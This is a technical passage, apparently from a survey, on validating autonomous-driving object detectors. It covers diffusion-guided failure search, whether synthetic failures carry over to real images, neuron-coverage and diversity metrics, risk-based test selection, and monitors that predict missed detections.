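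In a second experiment, they tested detectors that a student racing team had built to find cones around a track. The team's original detector had an AFFC of 83.9%, which rose to 89.6% after training with synthetic weather and extra images of orange cones. Further training did not help, and in snow the original detector did better than all the later ones. As with TigAug, the training and the tests used similar artificial weather, so the gain may not occur in real weather. The original cone detector was based on YOLOv5s, which scored 43.0% on street photographs, so an AFFC depends heavily on the task and the images.

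### Letting the detector steer an image generator

Adding fog to a photograph leaves everything else in it unchanged, but a diffusion model can create a whole new scene. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The difficulty is getting it to produce images on which a particular detector fails.

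HyNeA, from Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, does this by attaching a second, trainable network to the diffusion model:

1. The diffusion model generates a street scene, guided by a text prompt and a map showing which regions should be road, car and so on.
2. The detector processes the scene. HyNeA continues only if the chosen class is the most likely one for at least one of the five most confident detections.
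3. HyNeA calculates a loss with two parts: how far the picture has moved from its first version, and how far the class scores of the top five detections are from a chosen wrong result.
4. It works out how each weight in the attached network affects the loss, and adjusts those weights slightly. The detector and the diffusion model stay as they were.
5. It generates the scene again and repeats the process until the detector's output changes.

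The detector's class scores therefore steer the generator. In step 4, HyNeA backpropagates the loss from those scores to the pixels, and from the pixels into the generator. The first part of that path runs through the detector, so the method needs the detector's gradients. Weissl and colleagues call the method white-box, and using it does require the supplier to give access to the detector's internals.

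They tested YOLOv8 with a diffusion model trained on real road scenes, and compared HyNeA with GIFTbench, a black-box method. GIFTbench keeps a population of noise patterns, mixes and mutates them, and uses the detector's output to decide which to keep. Each method produced 50 test images, ten for each of five classes:

| | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Access | white-box | black-box |
| Average share of top detections whose class changed | 1.00 | 0.72 |
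| Detector runs per test image | about 6 | about 232 |
| Time per test image | 113 seconds | 175 seconds |

With gradients, the search needed about one-fortieth as many runs of the detector but took only about a third less time, because tracing the loss back through a diffusion model is slow. The number of runs matters if a supplier charges for each query or if the detector runs on slow hardware. A tester with a copy of the detector on a desktop computer benefits less. The two methods also differ in other ways, so gradients may not explain the whole gap.

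HyNeA's failure rate of 1.00 is high by design, because the search continues until the detector's output changes. Some of these changes may not be errors. If the generator gradually turns a car into a hedge, the detector is right to stop reporting a car. Weissl and colleagues asked people to check whether the original object was still there, but only for everyday objects such as pizzas and teddy bears. The raters confirmed that it was in 79% of HyNeA's images and 46% of GIFTbench's. Nobody rated the road scenes, though the published examples appear to keep their structure. If the 79% also held for road scenes, about a fifth of the apparent failures would be doubtful.

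*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures using written instructions instead of gradients. It starts from images on which the network meets a requirement, such as labeling a traffic cone in the vehicle's path as a cone. An image-editing model then changes something that should not matter, such as the background. A vision-language model compares the edited images on which the network fails with their originals and identifies what changed, and the next round of edits concentrates on those features. The method is black-box because it needs only the network's outputs.

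One of the three networks in the study was a detector, a version of YOLOv8 that finds cones and pedestrians for a small NASA rover. A separate classifier classified 95.5% of the edited rover images as still meeting the condition in the requirement, such as a cone in the rover's path. Changing several parts of the background together caused more failures than changing one feature. On average, 16.3% of the tests failed, but that figure combines the detector's results with those of a steering network and a network that segments Mars images.

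The 95.5% figure also limits what a low failure rate can show. If the detector fails on 60 of 1,000 edited images, up to 45 of those 60 may no longer have a cone in the path, and the classifier that counts them also makes mistakes. Someone would have to look at the 60 images before reporting a defect.

SeFaR's main advantage over HyNeA is that it gives a developer something to act on. On the steering network, for instance, it found that painting the vehicle ahead green made the network break a rule against accelerating in 39.7% of tests. This suggests a gap in the training data, which a developer would have to guess at if given only a folder of 50 strange street scenes.

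### Do the failures recur on real images?

A detector might fail on a generated image because the scene is hard or because the image has a flaw that no camera would produce. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists many differences that can affect a detector, including differences in object appearance, sensor behaviour and background complexity.

Much of the evidence concerns training rather than testing. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025), for example, found that traffic detectors trained only on simulated data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, did poorly on real data. The simulated and real data therefore differ, but a detector trained on real images could still fail on the same scenes in the simulator and on the road, so the result does not settle whether failures in simulation predict real ones.

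To find out, a tester has to compare the detector's performance on matched pairs of synthetic and real images. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, propose a measure of how differently a detector performs on each synthetic object and its real counterpart. They demonstrate it on rocks in lunar landscapes. Matched pairs are hard to get for streets, because the real and synthetic scenes must have the same objects in the same places.

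*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) compared how hiding part of a car affected detection in generated images and in images built from real photographs of cars. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 means that the order is identical. This is the most direct evidence here that results from synthetic tests can carry over to real images, but it covers only occlusion because the method for building images from photographs could only move one object.

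A rank correlation also ignores the size of an effect. Suppose three levels of occlusion reduce a detector's confidence in detecting a car to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on generated images, and to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on real ones. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. But at a confidence cut-off of 0.5, the detector misses the car only in the third generated image. Synthetic images may therefore be more useful for ranking conditions by difficulty than for finding the point at which the detector fails.

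The generator's quality matters too. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) compared detections on real driving images with detections on versions rendered from a reconstructed 3D scene. The detections agreed most when the images were similar according to measures based on neural networks' features, while pixel-by-pixel accuracy was a weaker indicator of this agreement. A tester choosing between generators should therefore give little weight to a small pixel difference.

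A simple edit such as artificial darkening might give misleading results. Pettersen and Zhu concluded that their detectors can work effectively at night because detection stayed at its best level until the photographs were almost black. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes and found that performance fell by up to 62.9% in night-time conditions. The two studies used different detectors and measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But dimming a daytime photograph keeps its even lighting and adds no headlight glare or pools of streetlight, so high scores on dimmed photographs are weak evidence about driving at night.

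The best way to check a specific failure is to recreate it. If a search finds that the detector misses cyclists in front of striped shop awnings, the tester can look for such scenes in recordings from the fleet or stage one on a closed course. Checking a known failure is much cheaper than looking for unknown ones on the road, so a search can be worth running even if many of its findings are false.

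### Why a search's failure rate is not the detector's

A search looks for failures, so the share of its images on which the detector fails is a poor measure of how often the detector fails in traffic. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues trained a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a traffic sign, and used the pictures to test a traffic-sign classifier. When they chose the numbers at random, the classifier failed on 7.78% of the pictures. When they adjusted the numbers using the classifier's gradients, a white-box method, the same classifier failed on 75.87%. The rate rose to about 91% when they let the search move twice as far from its random starting points.

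Even the 7.78% is not a failure rate for real roads, because the generator's random sampling does not match how often signs, lighting and dirt vary on real streets. To estimate a failure probability from failures, a tester needs the operational distribution, meaning how often each condition occurs in real driving. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) estimated such a probability for a whole driving system, at roughly one failure in 10,000 simulations.

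Some searches take likelihood into account from the start. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina et al., 2022) uses reinforcement learning to find sequences of simulated rain, fog and snow that make a lidar system lose track of objects or mispredict their paths. The method favours likely disturbances, and it found failures with smaller disturbances than the baseline methods did. A developer would probably want to fix these failures first. However, they are only examples, and finding them does not show how many others exist.

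A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The detector may be good, or the search may have left out the conditions that cause failures or run out of budget too early. A tester who reports "no failures found" should therefore state which conditions the search varied, how many images it tried and how it chose them.

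## Measuring how thoroughly a detector has been tested

A search that finds no failures may have stopped too early, so testers want a rule for when to stop. For ordinary software they often use code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a branch they never enter. At 60% coverage, an engineer knows that 40% of the code has not run and can look up which lines, though even full coverage does not prove a program correct.

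Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly every image runs the same code with the same weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input reached 100% code coverage in most of the systems tested but activated fewer than 10% of the units. The paper proposed counting the units (which it calls neurons) that tests activate, instead of the lines of code they run.

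### Neuron coverage of five units

A unit counts as activated if its value for some test image exceeds a threshold $t$. Neuron coverage is the share of units that a test set $T$ activates:

$$\text{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n : a(n,x)>t \text{ for at least one } x\in T\}|}{N}$$

Here $a(n,x)$ is the activation of unit $n$ for image $x$, and $N$ is the number of units. Take a made-up network with five units in one layer, and three test images:

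| Unit | Empty road by day | Pedestrian by day | Pedestrian at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the empty road activates A and D, so coverage is 2/5. The daytime pedestrian adds B, which raises coverage to 3/5. The night-time pedestrian activates only B, so coverage stays at 3/5. By this measure the third image is redundant, though it is probably the hardest of the three for a detector.

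The result also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25 the same three images activate all five units, which raises coverage from 60% to 100%, and at 0.75 they activate only A, which lowers it to 20%. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) found a similarly large effect in a real detector, YOLOv3, whose coverage on one set of photographs was 64.8% at a threshold of 0.25, 56.4% at 0.5, and 2.6% at 0.75.

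### Finer variants and surprise

Neuron coverage reduces each activation to on or off. Later criteria keep more of the information, and several of them compare each unit with the range of values it took on the training data. Suppose that this range was 0 to 1 for every unit in the example except A, which never exceeded 0.85 in training. Four of the variants that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) define in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* then give these results:

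| Criterion | What it counts | Formula | Three images above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-multisection coverage | the sections $s_n$ that the images reach when each unit's training range is cut into $k$ equal parts | $\sum_n s_n/(kN)$ | 11/20 = 55%, with $k=4$ |
| Boundary coverage | units that go above ($u$) or below ($\ell$) their training range | $(u+\ell)/(2N)$ | 1/10 = 10% |
| Strong activation coverage | units that go above it | $u/N$ | 1/5 = 20% |
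| Top-$k$ coverage | units ($m$) that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for some image | $m/N$ | 2/5 = 40%, with $k=1$ |

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, looks at many units together. It measures how far the activations for a new image are from those for the training images. In the distance-based version, $\alpha(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, $x_a$ is the nearest training image of the class that the network predicts for $x$, and $x_b$ is the training image of any other class that is nearest to $x_a$:

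$$\text{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\rVert}$$

If a new pedestrian is at a distance of 2 from the nearest training pedestrian, and that training pedestrian is at a distance of 4 from the nearest cyclist, the surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. A pedestrian in an unusual costume might be at a distance of 6, which gives 6/4 = 1.5 if the distance to the nearest cyclist is still 4. The likelihood-based version estimates the density $\hat f$ of the training activations and uses $-\log \hat f(\alpha(x))$ as the surprise, where $\alpha(x)$ is the activation vector of the new image.

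On this view, a good test set should include images ranging from familiar to very strange. Surprise coverage measures this by dividing the range of surprise values into equal buckets and reporting the share that contain at least one test image. With ten buckets between 0 and 2, the two pedestrians above would fall into two different buckets, giving 20% coverage.

The distance-based version assumes one predicted class per image. A detector returns many boxes, so a tester would have to calculate surprise separately for each box, from the activations around it. Guo and colleagues therefore list this version as specific to classification and the likelihood-based one as more general.

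### Measuring coverage and raising it

These criteria are grey-box, like most in Guo and colleagues' survey, because measuring them requires only activations and, often, the training data.

DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, is nevertheless a white-box tool, because it uses gradients to push coverage up. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image that they all assign to the same class $c$. It then changes the image step by step to increase

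$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms make network $j$ disagree with the others, so the disagreement replaces human labels as the oracle. The last term is the activation of a unit $n$ that no test has yet activated, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. In one case, a slightly darker version of a road image made a steering network turn right into a guardrail instead of left. DeepXplore's images reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones.

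A tester without gradients can raise coverage by trial and error. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a program randomly alters an image, runs the network on it, and keeps the altered image for further changes if it activates a part of the network that earlier images did not. This takes more runs of the network than a search that uses gradients, but it needs only grey-box access.

### Why more coverage should mean fewer hidden faults

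The case for using neuron coverage as a stopping rule rests on an analogy with code, and each step of the analogy needs defending:

1. Each unit does a distinct part of the network's work, as a statement does in a program. Pei and colleagues themselves caution that one cannot always match a unit to a particular object or property.
2. Images that activate the same units behave alike, so a tester needs only one of them. For code, this assumption is often reasonable. For networks, tiny deliberate changes to an image can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*.
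3. Activating more units exposes more faults. Without this, high coverage would be no reason to stop testing, and low coverage no reason to continue.

The last step is the most important, and there is reason to doubt it. A faulty line of code can often cause a failure by itself, but a network's output depends on many units acting together. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a network that mistakes a clown's face for a car when its "nose" and "red" units are both active. Ordinary photographs of noses and of red cars would activate each unit separately without revealing the error. In the five-unit example, three images reach 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.25, yet they produce only 3 of the 32 possible combinations of active and inactive units.

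Only experiments can show whether this matters in practice, because neuron coverage could still work if images that activate new units also tended to produce new combinations.

### A test on person detection

Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe their study as the first to examine whether coverage is needed for testing an object detector. They trained YOLOv3 to find people in CrowdHuman, a set of indoor and outdoor crowd photographs. They used about 10,000 images for training and kept another 5,000 for finding bugs.

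Their program altered each of these images in several ways. It changed the brightness, contrast, colour or sharpness, applied filters, flipped the image horizontally, and shifted it by up to two pixels. If the result was still recognisable by an automatic check, the program also rescaled and cropped it. An image $x$ counted as a bug if

$$\frac{\text{mAP}(x_{\text{altered}})}{\text{mAP}(x_{\text{original}})}\le\alpha$$

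with $\alpha$ set to 0.6 or 0.3. A stricter definition also required the altered image to have higher coverage than the original. Suppose an alteration lowers the score on an image from 0.80 to 0.40. The ratio is 0.5, so this is a bug at 0.6 but not at 0.3. If coverage also falls, from 56% to 55%, the stricter definition discards the image even though the detector did much worse on it.

The program sampled 1,000 images in each of three rounds, then, in five more rounds, made further changes to the bugs it had found. In a separate series, Pavlitskaya and colleagues used the Daedalus attack, which makes non-maximum suppression fail so that the detector returns many false boxes. They then retrained the detector with the bugs added to its training data, using the same settings as before. Each series produced ten retrained detectors, eight with a coverage requirement (four versions, each at both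 values of $\alpha$) and two without.

The original detector had an mAP of 43.45% on clean test images and 28.71% on attacked ones. These are the average improvements relative to the original detector:

| Bugs used for retraining | Test images | With coverage | Without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alterations | clean | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary alterations | corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
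| Ordinary alterations | attacked | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Attacks | clean | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Attacks | corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Attacks | attacked | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Retraining helped a lot, but the coverage requirement did not. The detectors trained without it did slightly better in five of the six comparisons. Each series had only two detectors, so these small differences could be chance. The table is therefore better evidence that the requirement added nothing than that it did harm.

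Part of the gain on clean images may come from extra training photographs rather than from fixing bugs. The retraining data included the original versions of the failing images as well as the altered ones, so the retrained detectors had seen more photographs than the original detector.

The comparison may also be unfair to coverage. The stricter definition can only remove bugs, so the detectors with a coverage requirement probably trained on fewer extra images and still performed nearly as well. The requirement also compares each altered image only with its own original, whereas a stopping rule would measure whether the image activates units that the rest of the test set has missed. The study is therefore strong evidence against using coverage to pick images for retraining, but weaker evidence against using it to judge a whole test set.

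At a threshold of 0.5, the original detector's coverage on whole test sets was 56.4% for clean images, 56.1% for corrupted ones and 57.0% for attacked ones. The detector performed far worse on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, yet coverage was slightly lower on them, so a tester looking only at coverage would have had no reason to add them.

### Diversity of the test images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues directly tested the link between coverage and faults, as well as an alternative to coverage that does not require running the network. They studied classifiers, not detectors, on small images of handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects.

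Their alternative is geometric diversity, which measures how different the images in a test set are from one another. A public image network, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of features. If the rows of the matrix $V$ are these lists, the diversity of the set $S$ is

$$G(S)=\det(VV^{\mathsf T})$$

The diversity of a test set is the squared volume of the shape that its images' feature lists span. With two features, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while the near-duplicates (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01. Two identical images make the diversity zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first. The method is black-box in a strong sense because a tester could compare test sets before receiving the detector.

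Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped misclassified images that had similar features and the same kind of mistake, and counted each group as one fault. A set with 50 failures from one cause therefore scored lower than a set with ten failures from ten causes. They checked the grouping by retraining two classifiers on 85% of the images in one group at a time. The retrained classifiers correctly classified about two-thirds of the remaining images in that group but fewer than a third of the images in other groups, which suggests that the groups reflect different causes.

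They then drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images and compared each measure with the number of faults that the sets revealed. There were 30 comparisons per measure, one for each combination of six classifier-dataset pairs and five set sizes:

| Measure | Comparisons with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| $k$-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-$k$ coverage | 4 of 30 |
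| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 of 30 |

Across the seven coverage criteria, 18 of 210 correlations were positive and significant, whereas chance alone would produce about five. Any real relationship is therefore weak. More diverse test sets did not reliably have higher coverage either, as only 13 of 175 correlations between diversity and coverage were positive and significant.

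Geometric diversity did much better, but its correlations were mostly around 0.3, which leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in the ranking of test sets unexplained. The result may also be partly circular. Diversity was measured with the same VGG-16 features used to group the faults, so a set that is more spread out in those features may touch more groups simply because of its spread. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this in two of the classifiers by grouping all the test images, including the correctly classified ones, and found that sets covering more of these groups did not reveal more faults. This makes circularity less likely, but a measure of faults based on different features would be a stronger test.

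The method can also overstate how diverse a detector's test images are if it uses features of the whole image. Two street scenes with very different buildings and skies but nearly identical pedestrians would look diverse, even though detecting the pedestrians is almost the same task in both. A tester could instead calculate the features from a crop around each pedestrian, but this requires labels or at least bounding boxes.

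### How defenders of coverage reply

One reply is that early criteria were too crude. Guo and colleagues report that the number of publications on coverage dipped in 2021, as doubts about the existing criteria grew, and recovered from 2022 with new criteria. Some of the new criteria count only units that matter to the network's decisions. NeuraL Coverage has no on-off threshold and measures how much each unit's activation varies across the test set and how units in a layer vary together. It could therefore detect some of the combinations that neuron coverage ignores.

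This is a reasonable response to the five-unit example, but refining the criteria has not always helped. Surprise coverage also considers many units at once, and it did no better than the simple criteria in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' study. They wanted to include two other refined criteria but could not get the available software to work reliably on their networks, so their results are not evidence against those two.

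Another reply is that coverage finds different faults, even if it does not find more. Pei and colleagues argue that a search which only maximises wrong answers may keep finding the same underlying error. Yang and colleagues provide some support. Using four image datasets and nine classifiers, they repeated an earlier study that had questioned coverage and confirmed that coverage-driven search found fewer failures than gradient-based attacks. However, retraining a classifier on the attacks did not repair the failures that coverage-driven search had found. This held even when both methods could only make small changes to pixel values, so the rotations and blurring in the original coverage tool do not explain it.

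Yang and colleagues found less support for coverage itself. They separated the generated images that raised coverage from those that did not, retrained classifiers on each group, and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups of classifiers. The unusual failures may therefore come from the random alterations, which a tester can make without seeing any activations. On this evidence, grey-box access has helped little in deciding when to stop testing.

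### Covering combinations of driving conditions

Testers can also measure coverage over the conditions that the detector will meet. This black-box approach fits the operational design domain, which already lists those conditions. Its results are easier to act on than a report that unit 4,817 never activated, because a test team can fill a gap such as "no tests with distant pedestrians at night".

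The difficulty, as with a grid search, is the number of combinations. If the tester distinguishes four kinds of weather, three light levels, three distances and three degrees of occlusion, there are 108 combinations. Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors occur together in some test. There are 63 such pairs here, and 12 well-chosen scenes can cover them all.

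Testing pairs of conditions instead of all combinations assumes that failures depend on at most two conditions. The 12 scenes may miss a failure that occurs only when a pedestrian is far away in the rain at night, because they can include at most 48 of the 135 possible triples of conditions. One scene per pair is also weak evidence, since a detector can succeed on one rainy night and fail on another.

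Some black-box criteria do not need a list of conditions. Guo and colleagues describe two that use a network trained to compress images into a few numbers, then measure how many combinations of those numbers the test set includes. One of them, Input Distribution Coverage, first removes images that are too unlike the training data. This avoids testing irrelevant images, but it might also remove images of a smoke-filled street, which a vehicle could encounter. Other criteria count combinations of labels, such as images that contain both a bus and a cyclist. Researchers developed these for networks that assign several labels to an image, but they extend naturally to detectors. However, Guo and colleagues note that black-box criteria remain largely confined to classification.

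### RISC: choosing conditions by risk

Most test teams cannot label or inspect every image they have, so they need to decide which conditions to cover first. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a protocol for this called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. Hüger works at Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. A slice is a subset of the images that share a risky condition, such as night or a pedestrian near a parked car. The protocol has five steps:

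1. Engineers draw up a list of slices, if they wish with suggestions from a language model. In the trial, GPT-5.5 Thinking proposed slices and a person cut the list down to those that simple signals could identify.
2. They write each slice as a rule that a program can apply, and give it a weight. The weight rises with the severity of a miss, with how often the condition occurs, with how hard it is for the detector, and with the risk that good average results will make people trust the detector too much there.
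3. The program tags each image with its slices. It recognises night from low brightness, for example, and crowds from the number of people that a detector finds.
4. It adds up the weights of each image's slices, plus an optional term for signals such as low confidence, and selects the images with the highest totals.
5. The tester reports the results and states which slices had too few images to support a conclusion.

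The trial selected 200 test frames from 1,000 front-camera frames in the Zenseact Open Dataset. The weights were 0.23 for pedestrians possibly hidden by vehicles, 0.19 for night, 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians, 0.11 for glare, 0.08 for crowds and 0.05 for blur. A frame with a crowd of distant people next to a parked van would score 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.23 = 0.46, the highest in the trial.

The selection changed the mix of conditions considerably:

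| Slice | All 1,000 frames | 200 random frames | 200 frames chosen by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly hidden by a vehicle | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Small or distant | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Crowd | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Blur | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Glare | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Night | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Hüger then ran YOLOv8n, a very small detector, on the selected frames and compared its boxes with the dataset's labels. In the main result, 34.0% of randomly selected frames belonged to a slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian, compared with 35.0% of frames selected by a simple hand-written rule and 98.5% of frames selected by risk.

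Most of that gap arises because the measure excludes missed pedestrians in frames that belong to no slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belong to none. A random selection would therefore be expected to score only about 37% even if the detector failed on every frame. It scored 34.0%, so roughly nine in ten of the random frames in a slice contained a miss, compared with 98.5% of the frames chosen by risk. The protocol concentrated the test on the conditions the engineers had listed, but it was only slightly better than random selection at finding failures within them.

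Finding failures was also easy with this detector, which missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3% in the risk-based set, whose frames were supposed to be riskier. Hüger attributes the lower rate to the risk-based set having more frames in which the detector had found at least one person.

The tagging has a weakness, because three of the slices (hidden, small and crowded pedestrians) depend on boxes from a YOLO detector. If that detector misses every pedestrian in a frame, the frame cannot enter any of these slices, and it scores zero unless it is also dark, blurred or full of glare. The protocol could therefore rank the most complete failures last. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the tested detector's weaknesses. A larger, independent detector would reduce the problem, and the tester could use existing labels where the frames have them.

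Adding up weights can also leave out a rare condition. None of the pool's three frames with glare were selected, because enough frames with a small pedestrian scored higher to fill the selection. Hüger suggests combining the ranking with a quota for each slice. Even a quota could not have produced more than two night-time frames, so the protocol's last step requires the tester to state that the trial provides little evidence about detection at night.

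The protocol does not specify how many frames a slice needs to count as covered. That number depends on how low a failure rate the tester has to demonstrate, and some statistical methods calculate it by dividing driving into equivalence classes.

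## Using a detector's internal signals to predict its errors

A detector's activations can be used to measure a test set's neuron coverage, and they can also help predict errors on individual frames. A second model, often called a monitor, estimates whether the detector is failing on a frame or has missed a particular object. To train most monitors, developers run the detector on labelled frames, mark the frames where it fails, and train the monitor to distinguish them from the rest. Once trained, the monitor can run on unlabelled frames.

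On the road, an alarm could make the vehicle hand control to a driver or, if there is no driver, slow down or stop. In validation, a tester can run the monitor over unlabelled recordings and send the most suspicious frames to annotators first, or look for what the flagged frames have in common. False alarms matter much less in validation, where they waste some of an annotator's time, than on the road, where they could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

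A monitor's missed-error rate is the share of failing frames that it does not flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good frames that it flags. Both depend on the alarm threshold, and lowering it reduces missed errors but increases false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two failing frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the monitor ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

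### Why low confidence does not reveal a missing box

The simplest monitor, which raises an alarm when the detector's confidence is low, can overlook missed objects because the detector gives confidence scores only to the boxes it returns. For example, if a frame shows three pedestrians and the detector returns two boxes with scores of 0.95 and 0.91, no summary of those scores would indicate the missed pedestrian. *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same objection to uncertainty estimates in general, because they cover only the objects that the detector has found.

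In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried using a low top confidence score in a frame as a warning that a lidar detector had missed a road user. The AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than chance. They think this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top score. If so, the number of boxes might be a better warning than their scores, but they did not test this.

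Candidate boxes can help predict some misses, because a well-placed candidate that scored just under the cut-off could serve as a warning. But Miller and colleagues showed that different parts of a detector can cause a miss, and there is no such candidate when the network never proposed a box in the right place.

### Monitors that need no access to the network

Yang and colleagues trained a separate network that receives only the camera image and draws boxes around the cars it expects the detector to miss. They argue that testers cannot simply list the causes of misses. For the two detectors they examined, more than 28% of the missed cars were fully inside the image, mostly visible, within 50 metres and at least 25 pixels high.

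The training data came from running the detector, SSD, on the KITTI driving images and keeping the 5,184 in which it missed at least one car. On the test portion of these images, the predictor found 88.10% of the missed cars, and 81.95% of its boxes were right.

These figures are probably better than the method would achieve on the road. SSD was trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, while the predictor was trained on KITTI. The predictor may therefore be partly just a better car detector for KITTI, and a comparison with a second ordinary detector trained on the same images would have helped to test this. Every test image also contained a car that SSD had missed. The 81.95% leaves out the roughly 30% of KITTI images in which SSD missed nothing, where any alarm from the predictor would have been false.

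Yang and colleagues also tested the predictor on two other sets of driving images without retraining it. Adding its boxes to SSD's raised the F1 score by 8.22% on nuScenes, a set of real recordings, and by 4.84% on images from a video game. Some of what the predictor had learned carried over, but it still had the advantage of having trained on road images.

A tester can also measure how stable each detection is. Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025), in *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, recolour each detected object in several ways, rerun the detector, and calculate

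$$U = 0.25\,U_{\text{box}} + 0.75\,U_{\text{score}}$$

where $U_{\text{score}}$ is the variance of the confidence score and $U_{\text{box}}$ is the average variance of the box's position, width and height. In effect this is a metamorphic test run on every object, since a new paint colour should not affect whether the detector finds a car. It needs only boxes and scores. On 1,484 test images, the score variance was about four times as high for false boxes as for correct ones.

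This cannot find a missed object directly, because there is nothing to recolour. Sahu and colleagues instead lower the confidence cut-off, which brings back some missed objects along with many false boxes, and then discard the unstable boxes:

| Confidence cut-off | Highest $U$ allowed | Correct boxes | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no limit | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 |
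| 0.01 | no limit | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 |

The last row has 807 more correct boxes and 30 fewer false ones than the first. However, Sahu and colleagues appear to have tuned the weights in the formula on the test images, and they do not show what an ordinary cut-off between 0.01 and 0.25 would have achieved. The method processed five frames per second with a large version of YOLOv8, so for now it is better suited to analysing recordings than to running in a moving vehicle.

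### Box uncertainty from dropout and from the weights

Running the detector repeatedly with dropout on also shows how stable each box is, but it changes the detector. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, wanted uncertainties for the boxes that the original network outputs. They treat each trained weight as the centre of a bell curve, which is narrow if the training data determine the weight closely and wide if they do not. They then draw ten random sets of changes $\eta_j$ from these curves and calculate how fast each box moves in response:

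$$\frac{f(x;\theta+\varepsilon\eta_j)-f(x;\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the detector's output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny step. A box whose ten results vary widely is uncertain. The method requires no retraining, but it is white-box because it uses the weights and needs gradients to set the widths of the curves.

The test used CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes. A box counted as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the average for that method, and as accurate or inaccurate according to its IoU with the true box. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of the accurate boxes each method flagged, but the three ratios they do report are enough to calculate it:

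| | Dropout, 10 runs | Exact gradients | Sampled weights, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate boxes flagged | 9% | 14% | 40% |
| Accurate boxes flagged (calculated) | about 6% | about 33% | about 36% |
| Time | 525 ms | 10,636 ms | 542 ms |

The new method is about 20 times as fast as the exact calculation, and it flags over four times as many inaccurate boxes as dropout does. But it flags accurate boxes almost as often as inaccurate ones, so at this threshold the tester learns very little from a flag. Full access to the weights did not produce clearly better warnings than dropout. All three methods assess only the boxes the detector produces, so none can reveal an object the detector missed.

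### Backbone activations

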